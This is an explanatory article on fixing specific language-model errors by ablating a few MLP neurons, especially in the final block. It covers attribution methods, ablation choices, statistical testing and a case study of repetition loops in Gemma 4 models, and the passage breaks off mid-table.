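# Repairing model errors by ablating a few final-block MLP neurons, and the limits of such repairs

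## What it means to repair an error by removing neurons

A large language model predicts each next word by passing lists of numbers through a stack of nearly identical layers. When a trained model makes a specific mistake, the usual remedy is more training, which can change billions of the model's weights. Some researchers instead look for the few units, or neurons, that push the model towards the wrong answer, and switch them off.

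Removing neurons to fix an error is one form of what software engineers call repair. *RepTran* (2026), which proposes a method for correcting transformers' misclassifications, uses the term for finding and modifying problematic neurons or weights. It distinguishes these from "knowledge neurons", an earlier term for harmless units that store facts.

Removing neurons is an appealing way to repair an error because a list of a dozen neurons is short enough for a person to study, and anyone who dislikes the result can switch the neurons back on. It is much less obvious whether a dozen neurons can account for a mistake. This depends on how a neuron's activity reaches the output.

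### Blocks, logits and the margin

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which a stack of blocks then updates. Each block contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running total. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, any component can influence any later component, not just the next one, because all outputs go into the same sum.

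*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines Gaperon, a model on the Llama design. Gaperon has 32 blocks, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each token position.

After the last block the model normalises the vector (roughly, divides it by its own size) and multiplies it by an output matrix, which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Out comes one raw score per token, the logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. Repair studies mostly care about the difference between two logits, the margin:

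$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

Say the correct answer has a logit of 11.2 and a wrong one has 11.8. The margin is −0.6, and the model gets the question wrong. A repair has to lift that number above zero. (Strictly, the correct token also has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, but usually one rival matters.)

### What counts as a neuron

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of a block's MLP. It has an activation, which is a single number that changes with the input, and a write vector, which training has fixed. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the result to the residual stream. The whole MLP is just the sum of these products:

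$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its write vector. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines neurons in this way, as one scalar times one row of the MLP's output matrix.

Models differ in how they compute the activation. For each neuron, GPT-2 takes the dot product of the input with that neuron's own vector and passes the result through a smooth curve called GELU, which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and maps negative values to about zero. So a GPT-2 neuron either adds its write vector or does almost nothing.

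Current models mostly use a gated form instead. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes one version, SwiGLU, as a standard component of modern transformers. Here each neuron takes two dot products with its input and multiplies them, after putting one of the two through a curve much like GELU:

$$a_j = \text{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(v_j \cdot x)$$

The vector $g_j$ is the gate, and $v_j$ is the ordinary input vector. The second factor can take either sign. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the activation of a gated neuron can therefore be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its write vector. So the same neuron can raise the correct answer on one question and lower it on another, and its write vector alone is not enough to label it "the neuron for the wrong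 answer".

### Why the final block attracts this work

Suppose a researcher switches off a neuron in block 10 of 32. Its write vector disappears from the residual stream, so every later attention layer and MLP receives slightly different input. Some of them may offset part of the change, an effect known as self-repair. The only reliable way to learn the result is to run the model again.

The effect of removing a neuron is simpler to calculate in the final block, because only the normalisation and the output matrix follow the MLP. The neurons of one MLP also compute their activations in parallel from the same input, so removing one doesn't change the others. A neuron's contribution to the margin is then approximately its activation times the dot product of its write vector with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Researchers call this kind of calculation direct logit attribution.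 *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes it out for whole attention and MLP layers, and *ACE* (2025) does so for single neurons.

Both of those derivations leave out the normalisation, so they give only the approximate effect of removing a neuron. Removing a neuron changes the size of the vector, which changes the number the model divides by and therefore every other component's contribution. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) holds this divisor fixed, and in one worked example its contributions add up to within 0.04 logits of a true margin of 4.31. This is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate, because contributions computed with the divisor frozen at its actual value must add up to roughly the true margin. A harder test is to remove a component, let the divisor change, and compare the result with the estimate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference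 Time* (2025) did this for attention heads, and the estimates missed the true direct effect by about 49% on average (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error may well be smaller for a single MLP neuron, which will often be a smaller part of the vector than a head.

There is a saving grace in the algebra. Llama-style models normalise by dividing the whole vector by its root-mean-square size $s$ and then applying fixed weights, which can be folded into the output vectors $u$. For a neuron in the final block,

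$$m = \frac{1}{s}\,(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot \Big(r + \sum_j a_j w_j\Big)$$

where $r$ is the residual stream just before the final MLP. The divisor $s$ is positive and scales both logits alike, so it can stretch or shrink the margin but cannot change its sign. Go back to the margin of −0.6 and suppose that one neuron contributes −0.9 of it, and everything else +0.3. Without that neuron the margin will be somewhere near +0.3, perhaps 0.28 or 0.33, and it will certainly be positive. (GPT-2's older normalisation adds a constant after dividing, so the guarantee is not strict there.) For a one-token answer, then, simple addition settles whether a final-block ablation reverses the order of two candidates. In a longer answer each changed token becomes input for the next step, and the arithmetic no longer covers the whole reply.

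None of this means that errors *start* in the final block. It is the place where a neuron's effect is easiest to calculate.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Switching a neuron off means replacing its activation with another number, which researchers have to choose. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some dataset. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses zero ablation on a detected set of neurons in GPT-2 and leaves all the others alone.

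The choice between mean and zero ablation matters for repairs. If a neuron's activation averages 2.0 and is 2.1 on the question at hand, mean ablation changes it by 0.1. Zero ablation changes it by 2.1, and nearly all of that change is the same on every input. In effect, zero ablation removes whatever the neuron carried about this question and also adds a constant offset to the residual stream. If that offset favours "no" over "yes", it will correct many wrong "yes" answers, although the neuron may have carried no information about any of those questions.

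*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablation: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, in which the replacement value inserts misleading information. To separate them, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage, reasoning that any extra damage from another replacement must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by these standard methods came from the replacement value. The same reasoning applies to single neurons, but the percentages do not, because the components tested were attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

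Setting a neuron to its mean activation is not neutral either. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) mean-ablates whole residual-stream positions and compares this to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not give a vector that means "mediocre".

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its mean, its most common value ("peak" ablation), or its activation on another random input (resampling). They ablated increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. Mistral 7B's accuracy was 60.1% before ablation. With half its attention neurons ablated, accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean, 48.0% under zero, and between 17.9% and 27.0% under the three kinds of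 resampling. In a vision transformer, peak, mean and zero ablation gave statistically indistinguishable results.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results, whereas Li and Janson found that they differed widely. This is probably partly because Pochinkov and colleagues studied units inside attention, most of which have activations centred on zero, so their mean is nearly zero. They avoided MLP neurons because the activation function there biases activations towards positive values. The mean can then differ from zero, so their result offers little reassurance about zeroing MLP neurons.

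### From seeing what breaks to raising accuracy

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers ablated neurons mainly to see how much damage it did. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons in LSTM translation models, which predate transformers, by how closely their activity matched that of neurons in separately trained copies. Zeroing the top 50, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a translation score that runs to 100, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. A survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, likewise describes ablation as a way to find the neurons whose loss hurts performance most. But in most of the tests on a multilingual BERT model in Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), zeroing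 about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, left the error rate unchanged. (Their "neurons" are the numbers in a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons, and the same caution applies to much of the early literature.) Later work removed neurons to improve accuracy. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this on multiple-choice tests, but they used a search to choose the layer and removed between 5% and 40% of its neurons, far more than a few in the final block.

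### One corrected answer, three different claims

It is easy to claim too much when the aim of removing neurons is to improve a model. A language model asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger may well answer 9.11. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) recounts how the builders of a neuron-browsing tool for Llama-3.1-8B looked for the neurons responsible. Their main suspects were neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. A further search in the same paper found neurons in layers 7 to 15 that activated strongly on the "9.11" tokens during wrong replies. The case illustrates the reasoning behind such repairs, but it is not evidence about the final block because these are early and middle layers.

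Suppose a researcher zeroes some suspect neurons and the model now answers 9.8. Rerunning the model is enough to show that *the ablation corrects this answer* for this exact prompt.

Correcting the answer by removing neurons does not establish that those neurons caused the error in the original run. If the margin was −0.6, zeroing any set of final-block neurons whose contributions sum to less than −0.6 will correct the answer. One such set might carry the confusion with dates, while another might favour whichever number came last in the prompt, on every question, and have nothing to do with decimals. Hundreds of other sets might also work. Causation can also be partial. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines sign errors in mathematics, reports components that are necessary but not sufficient for an error.

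The claim that the model is now better depends on how it answers all the other questions. Software version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8, for example, and the model may need a neuron that links 9.11 with dates or verses when someone asks about those. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore scores a suppressed circuit on two sets of questions, one that the model used to get wrong and a separate clean set that checks whether correct behaviour survives. The claim does not depend on knowing the cause, since a model can score higher after an ablation even if nobody can explain why any particular answer changed.

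The clean set needs closer checking than the error set, because a decent model has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a model answers 1,000 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, an ablation that fixes 12 of the 20 errors does well on the error set. But if it also breaks 3% of the 1,000 correct answers, the model ends up with 18 fewer correct answers than before.

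## How neurons are ranked, removed and tested

A final block can have more than 10,000 MLP neurons, and on any given question most of them raise or lower the margin slightly. To repair an error, researchers usually score every neuron, remove the few that lower the margin most, and test the result on questions they didn't use to choose those neurons.

### The gradient-weighted contribution

Treat the margin $m$ as a function of one neuron's activation $a_i$. The gradient $\partial m / \partial a_i$ is the slope of that function at the current activation, or how much the margin rises per unit of extra activation. Zeroing the neuron moves its activation by $-a_i$. If the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, the margin would change by

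$$\Delta m \approx -a_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The product $c_i = a_i \, \partial m / \partial a_i$ is the neuron's gradient-weighted contribution. If $c_i$ is −1.0, the neuron lowers the margin by about one logit, and zeroing it should raise the margin by about the same amount. One backward pass produces the gradients for all neurons, so scoring ten thousand neurons takes about as much compute as scoring one.

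Both the gradient and the activation matter. A neuron with a gradient of +0.5 and an activation of −2 contributes −1.0, so judging it by its gradient alone would get the sign wrong. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven models and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. The size of the gradient closely predicted the size of the effect (average correlation 0.96), but predicting the direction also required the sign of the activation.

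The score should also match the planned ablation. For mean ablation, the predicted change is $(\bar a_i - a_i)\,\partial m/\partial a_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation. A neuron with a large but steady activation can therefore rank high for zero ablation and low for mean ablation.

Some studies differentiate a quantity other than the margin. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Gemma 4 models from repeating themselves endlessly when asked for long lists. They differentiated the log-probability of the repeated token and summed the scores over token positions. This compares the token with the whole vocabulary rather than with one rival, which suits a failure that has no single correct next token. They edited early and middle layers, so their method is useful here, but their results are not evidence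 about the final block.

### When the score is exact

For a neuron in the final block of a Llama-style model, the formula for the margin in the previous section gives the gradient directly. If the normalisation's divisor $s$ stays fixed, then

$$c_i = \frac{a_i}{s}\,(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot w_i$$

The margin is then linear in $a_i$, so zeroing the neuron changes the margin by exactly $-c_i$, and the score is the same as direct logit attribution.

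Ordinary automatic differentiation does not hold $s$ fixed, however. It also counts the neuron's effect on the divisor, which adds a second term to the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = \frac{1}{s}(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot w_i \;-\; m\,\frac{v \cdot w_i}{n s^2}$$

Here $v$ is the whole residual vector after the final MLP and $n$ is the number of entries in it. The extra term is usually small for a single neuron. If a neuron accounts for 2% of the vector's squared length, its score shifts by 2% of the margin, or 0.012 when the margin is −0.6. But the shifts add up across components. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so scores that include the extra term sum to roughly zero over all the components, whereas scores computed with $s$ fixed sum to the margin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*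 (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds the divisor fixed in every normalisation layer, including the last.

In a real ablation the divisor does change, from $s$ to some new value $s'$. The margin after removal is

$$m' = \frac{s}{s'}\,(m - c_i)$$

with $c_i$ computed at fixed $s$. As in the previous section, the divisor cannot change the sign, and a short calculation of $s'$ gives the new size.

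Two design choices complicate this, and Gemma 2 models have both. One is a cap on the logits, which replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$. The cap shrinks large values but preserves their order. The logits of 11.2 and 11.8 from the earlier example become about 10.71 and 11.23, so the margin shrinks from −0.6 to −0.52. The margin is no longer linear in the activation, but researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the logits before the cap.

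The other complication is that some blocks normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Removing one neuron then rescales all the others in that MLP, but not the rest of the stream, so simply adding the remaining contributions can give a margin with the wrong sign. Suppose the stream before the MLP contributes −0.5 to the margin, the suspect neuron −0.3 and the other neurons +0.45. Addition predicts a margin of −0.05 after removal, so the answer would still be wrong. But if the MLP's divisor falls by 15%, the other neurons' contribution grows to +0.53, the margin becomes +0.03 and the answer is correct.

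In earlier blocks the score is only an estimate, because the layers in between bend the line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the curvature of the margin, which for zero ablation means a missing term of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a_i^2}$$

This curvature does not appear to come from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of the activation function and the curvature of the whole network's response (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature made them far worse, with errors above 750%. A correction that uses the whole network's curvature takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82%. These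 tests swapped in activations from a second prompt, so the size of the error may be different for zero ablation.

The relationship between a neuron's activation and the output probability is closer to linear in some models than in others. Zhao and colleagues called a neuron linear if the two had a correlation of at least 0.95 when the activation was shifted by up to 2 units in either direction. About 97% of the sampled neurons in Llama2-7B met that standard, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. Even in a linear neuron, reducing an activation of 6 to zero is a shift of 6 units, well outside the tested range.

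Removing several neurons together adds another source of error in earlier blocks, because the neurons can affect one another through the layers in between. Zhao and colleagues shifted increasing numbers of neurons by small amounts and compared the predicted and actual changes. The correlation fell as the number of neurons grew, but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons. This problem does not arise in the final block, as long as no normalisation follows the MLP.

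### Integrated gradients, attribution patching and exact ablation

Integrated gradients is a way to deal with a bending line. Instead of using the slope at the current activation, it averages the slope over the whole path from a baseline, often zero, to the current activation:

$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\alpha a_i} d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers evaluate the slope at a few points. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps and a baseline of zero.

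Integrated gradients gives the exact effect of zeroing a neuron if only that neuron changes along the path and the steps are fine enough, because the average gradient times the change in activation equals the total change in output. But running a separate path for every neuron would take more compute than ablating each one. To score a whole layer with ten passes, researchers have to scale many neurons down together. Each neuron's score then reflects its effect while the others are also being scaled down, which is not quite the effect of removing it alone.

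For final-block neurons with $s$ fixed, the ten steps of integrated gradients are unnecessary. Arora and colleagues show that integrated gradients equals activation times gradient for any linear function, because the gradient is the same at every step.

Attribution patching applies the same first-order estimate to a different intervention, which replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a second prompt, $a_i'$. The estimated effect is $(a_i' - a_i)\,\partial m/\partial a_i$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a_i'$ is zero, the formula gives the change predicted by the gradient-weighted contribution, although *AtP* (2024) defines the method only for activations that occur on some prompt, which excludes zero and mean ablation. For a repair, a natural second prompt would be a slightly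 different version of the question that the model answers correctly. Many errors have no such version, which is one practical reason to use zero or the mean instead.

The most direct method is to ablate neurons one at a time and rerun the model each time. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), exact measurement of $k$ components on $n$ items takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes, whereas attribution patching takes on the order of $n$ forward and backward passes. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 16,384 neurons in each MLP, so testing every neuron of one layer on 500 questions would take about 8.2 million forward passes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) judged exact measurement across 27 layers of GPT-J too computationally demanding and used attribution patching instead.

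| Method | What happens to the activation | Passes to score 16,384 neurons on one item |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted contribution | Goes to zero (estimated) | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | Takes its value from a second prompt (estimated) | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Goes to zero, with the slope averaged along the way | About 10 forward, 10 backward |
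| One-at-a-time ablation | Goes to zero (measured) | 16,385 forward |

The final block is again an exception, because the formula for $m'$ gives the exact result for every neuron from a single forward pass. A researcher who works only on the final block and one-token answers therefore has little reason to use an approximation.

Other studies also show that more computation does not always produce a better ranking. On Llama2-7B, Zhao and colleagues timed a plain gradient at 0.149 seconds and integrated gradients at 19.3 seconds, about 130 times as long. The integrated gradients scores correlated with the measured slopes at 0.54, against 0.81 for the gradient with the activation's sign attached. That comparison is a little unfair to integrated gradients, which estimates the average slope from zero rather than the slope near the current activation. Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons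 Llama 3.1 8B needs to keep preferring the verb that agrees with its subject when the rest are set to their means. A one-pass method that treats the network's nonlinear parts as constants found smaller sufficient sets than integrated gradients with ten passes. They were looking for neurons that support a right answer rather than neurons that cause a wrong one, but both tasks depend on an accurate ranking.

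A compromise for earlier layers is to score every neuron with a fast estimate and measure only some of them exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the estimation errors for many neurons have the same sign. They measured a small sample, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for unmeasured neurons. They used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest scores. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all 256 measurements on the largest scores. Someone choosing neurons to ablate would gain less than those figures suggest, because adding the same number to every unmeasured neuron's estimate does not change their order, while the exact measurements of the top-scoring neurons can change the choice.

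### One neuron, two questions

Suppose a model gets a question wrong with a margin of −0.6. Four final-block neurons contribute −1.0, +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, and everything else in the model contributes −0.1. If the divisor stays fixed, zeroing the first neuron removes its −1.0 and raises the margin to +0.4. The correct answer now beats its rival, so the item is fixed. Zeroing only the third neuron would raise the margin to −0.4, which is not enough. Zeroing both would raise it to +0.6.

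Suppose the model answers a second question correctly with a margin of +0.5. The first neuron contributes +0.8 to that margin, perhaps because its activation has the opposite sign. Zeroing the neuron leaves a margin of −0.3, so the model now gets the question wrong.

| | Margin before | First neuron's contribution | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Second question | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
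| Average | −0.05 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

The neuron lowers the average margin across the two questions, so a ranking over both would list it as harmful. Removing it raises that average from −0.05 to +0.05, but the model still gets one of the two questions right.

### From a score to a tested repair

A full experiment runs roughly as follows.

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and separate the errors from the correct items. For each error, note the wrong answer that the model preferred. For each correct item, note the strongest rival. If answers are longer than one token, use the first token at which they differ.
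2. Divide both groups into three parts, for scoring, validation and testing.
3. Compute every neuron's contribution on every scoring item.
4. Average the contributions over the errors and rank the neurons from the most negative up. Average them over the correct items as well, and pass over any neuron that does a lot of good there.
5. Ablate the top 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on, and keep the size that gives the most fixed items minus broken items on the validation part.
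6. Ablate that set on the test part, once, and count the fixed and broken items.
7. Repeat the test with random sets of the same size from the same layer.

(Researchers can do all this once for all their data or separately for each dataset.)

Averaging is difficult because different errors can involve different neurons. Lazaridis and colleagues computed rankings for several loops that the same prompt produced in the same model. In the Gemma 4 model called E4B, the top 100 neurons for two different loops overlapped by about 10% on average. In the larger 31B model, the overlap was about 20%. A ranking from one or two errors is therefore a poor guide to which neurons are involved in another error.

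In the 31B model, removing only neurons that ranked highly on two different prompts clearly missed others that contributed to loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues tried this, loops fell from 13 in 64 runs to between 9 and 11. Adding the two scores together and removing the top 1,000 neurons left one loop, and removing a separate list of neurons from each prompt, 1,062 in all, left none. These counts come from the runs used to choose the edit, so the difference between the last two results means little.

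Choosing and testing neurons on the same items is a serious mistake here, because a layer has thousands of neurons and a researcher may have only a few dozen errors. The errors are also, by selection, items on which the neurons' contributions happened to add up to a negative number. Some neurons will have a very negative average over those items by luck and will rank at the top. Lazaridis and colleagues found that reversing the sign of one neuron in layer 10 of the E2B model eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 runs they had used to select the edit. On 96 new runs, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4.

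Random controls are needed because some items are so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance will change the answer, and a few of those changes will be improvements. The selected neurons therefore have to do better than the same number of random ones. In the E4B model with reasoning off, ablating three selected neurons left no loops in 48 held-out runs, while five random sets of three each left between 7 and 10. In the E2B model with reasoning on, the selected edit left one loop, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

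Five random sets are too few for a firm conclusion, as Lazaridis and colleagues acknowledge. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would still rank first of the six about 17% of the time. With 19 random sets, that chance would fall to 5%. The comparison may also be unfair, because highly ranked neurons tend to have large activations, whereas a random neuron may be nearly inactive on most inputs, so ablating it changes very little. A stricter control would draw random neurons with similarly large effects on the residual stream.

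### Reading a gain in accuracy

Suppose an ablation changes the outcome on 65 of 1,000 test items, with 40 fixed and 25 broken. The net gain is 15 items, so accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, researchers use McNemar's test, which ignores the 935 items whose outcome did not change. If the ablation made the model neither better nor worse, each changed item would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

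$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{fixed} - \text{broken})^2}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken}} = \frac{15^2}{65} = 3.46$$

The statistic has to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so this gain falls just short. An ablation that fixes 20 items and breaks 5 also gains 1.5 points, but its statistic is 9.0. The same gain is much more convincing when fewer items change in both directions, and readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

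For small counts, researchers use an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities. Removing the single E2B neuron resolved five loops on new runs and introduced three, which gives p = 0.73, very weak evidence that the removal helps.

An edit can produce a statistically significant improvement and still break some prompts that worked before. In another experiment, on Qwen3.5-4B, Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the signs of 100 neurons in layer 12 and tested the edit on 400 fresh prompts. By their own loop detector, the edit resolved 56 loops and introduced 24 (p = 0.00045), so the net improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

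McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same question. An ablation that fixes 40 rewordings of one question should count as fixing one question. The held-out runs for E4B came from only six prompts. With each run treated as independent, the estimated fall in the loop rate was 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 25.0. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, the interval ran from −2.1 to 49.0.

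### A higher average margin with lower accuracy

The average margin changes smoothly and needs fewer items to measure than accuracy, but it can't replace a count of correct answers because it can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose an ablation changes the margins on three questions from +0.2, +0.2 and −3.0 to −0.1, −0.1 and −1.0. The average margin improves from about −0.87 to −0.40, while the number of correct answers falls from two to zero.

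Kantamneni and Tegmark found a conflict of this kind in their study of addition. They gave GPT-J sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, ranked its neurons by attribution patching, kept the top-ranked ones and set the others to their means. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. Ablating some neurons raised the average logit difference, which made the ablation appear to help, but it lowered accuracy. The neurons they ranked came from many layers, so this is not a result about the final block.

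Their explanation is that the ablation greatly boosts the correct answer on some prompts and does nothing on others. They did not test this, and instead chose their set of neurons by accuracy. The explanation also seems incomplete. If the other prompts were unaffected, accuracy would stay level, so at least some correct answers must have dropped relative to a competing answer.

The way they measured logit difference suggests how that could happen. In their patching experiments, it is the rise in the correct answer's logit, not the gap between that logit and a wrong answer's. An ablation can therefore raise the logits of both the correct answer and a wrong one, and if the wrong one ends up higher, the model gets the sum wrong despite a better score. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low or 10 too high, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model strongly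 promotes both of these numbers alongside the right answer. Whether this explains their result is an open question, but measuring the gap would have accounted for the rise in the wrong answer's logit.

Even with a true margin, one very wrong answer can still dominate the average, as in the three-question example. For final-block neurons, $m - c_i$ has the same sign as the margin after removal, so a researcher can instead count how many scoring items each neuron's removal would fix and how many it would break. Ranking neurons by the difference between these counts targets accuracy directly, and a neuron gets no credit for improving the margin on an answer that stays wrong.

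## The view that a few neurons cause some specific errors

A model that handles thousands of requests sensibly can still fail on one kind of request, in much the same way each time, even after someone rewords it. Researchers who favour small repairs suspect that a handful of neurons cause such errors by responding to something in the text and repeatedly raising the probability of the same wrong token. The claim covers only narrow errors like these, not broad ones such as a general weakness at chemistry.

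There is some precedent for the view that a few neurons can cause a specific error. Lazaridis and colleagues took inspiration from work by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), who found that a single MLP neuron can control whether a safety-trained model refuses a request. If one neuron can control something as general as refusal, a few might well cause a specific error. Researchers can also test this view. If it is correct, removing the responsible neurons should prevent the error on new examples without harming the model's other abilities, while removing random neurons should not prevent it.

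### Endless lists in Gemma 4

The Gemma 4 repetition loops may well be a narrow habit. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the E2B model, with reasoning off, to list the 88 constellations in alphabetical order, it got the first 47 entries mostly right and then wrote "Volans" on the remaining 41 lines. It looped in 7 of 8 runs of this prompt. The larger models more often repeat one short phrase until they run out of tokens.

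A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, even though good text also repeats tokens. At a strong setting of 1.30, the penalty ruined at least 20 of the E4B model's 30 attempts to write a Rust program. The model invented commands such as "writable!", apparently because the penalty had lowered the score of the real one, "writeln!". A milder setting of 1.15 did no harm on this prompt, so the example doesn't rule out all penalties, but it shows why someone might prefer to edit only the parts of the model that produce the loop.

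Lazaridis and colleagues used eight prompts that asked for lists, such as the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon and the US presidents. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, both with and without reasoning, for 128 runs per model. A program flagged a run as a loop if it ended in an exactly repeating sequence of tokens or contained at least four consecutive list entries with the same content. On 81 outputs that humans had also judged, 88% of the program's flags were correct, and it flagged 82% of the repetitive outputs.

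To find where a loop came from, they took a run that had looped, zeroed the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the next repeated token. In one E2B loop, the model assigned a probability of 0.99997 to "Scor", the start of "Scorpius". Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 cut this to 0.017, zeroing the attention in layer 14 cut it almost to zero, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15 cut it to 0.002, while no other layer mattered.

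Removing neurons in layer 15 made the problem worse because the model settled on a different constellation, although layers 13 to 15 would seem the obvious place for a repair. Lazaridis and colleagues then tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20, generating complete answers each time. Layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores. Yet zeroing the most important neuron there, number 3513, changed the probability of the repeated word at that point in the loop by less than 0.0001.

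The proposed explanation is that the neuron has a tiny effect at each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens until the model is stuck. This is plausible, and it would explain why a test at a single token missed the neuron. However, the complete answers show only that editing the neuron matters at some point during generation, not that its effect builds up gradually.

Within a layer, they ranked neurons by gradient-weighted contribution and tested the top candidates on complete answers. Zeroing the three highest-ranked neurons in layer 10 of E2B reduced the number of looping runs from 13 to 4 out of 128. The four runs that still looped also got stuck on constellation names, but on different ones, so other neurons could evidently sustain the same failure.

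Reversing the sign of neuron 3513's write vector removed all 13 loops but lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by about 2.6 percentage points, the largest drop on any benchmark. A two-neuron edit multiplied that vector by −0.8 and tripled the write vector of a layer-12 neuron that counteracts the loop. This edit also left no loops, and its largest benchmark drop was 0.74 points.

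The last two edits are not ablations. Zeroing a neuron only removes its contribution, while a reversed neuron pushes the other way and may suppress a loop that other neurons produce. The zeroing result is therefore better evidence that layer 10 helps cause the loops, and it suggests that three neurons account for only part of the problem.

The other models needed edits of very different sizes. In E4B, Lazaridis and colleagues zeroed three neurons in layer 18, out of 430,080 MLP neurons in the whole model. In the 31B model they zeroed 1,062 neurons in layer 36, which is about 0.08% of the model's neurons but about 5% of that layer's, if the model's 60 layers are equally wide.

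The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Each layer also has a shared MLP that every token passes through. Removing 100 neurons from the shared MLPs lowered the score on a test of school mathematics by as much as 34 percentage points, so Lazaridis and colleagues instead switched off three whole experts out of 3,840. An expert contains many neurons, so this edit gives little evidence about whether a few neurons cause the loops.

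| Model | Selected edit | Layers edited | Loops in the 128 runs used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 10 and 12 of 35 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 of 42 | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
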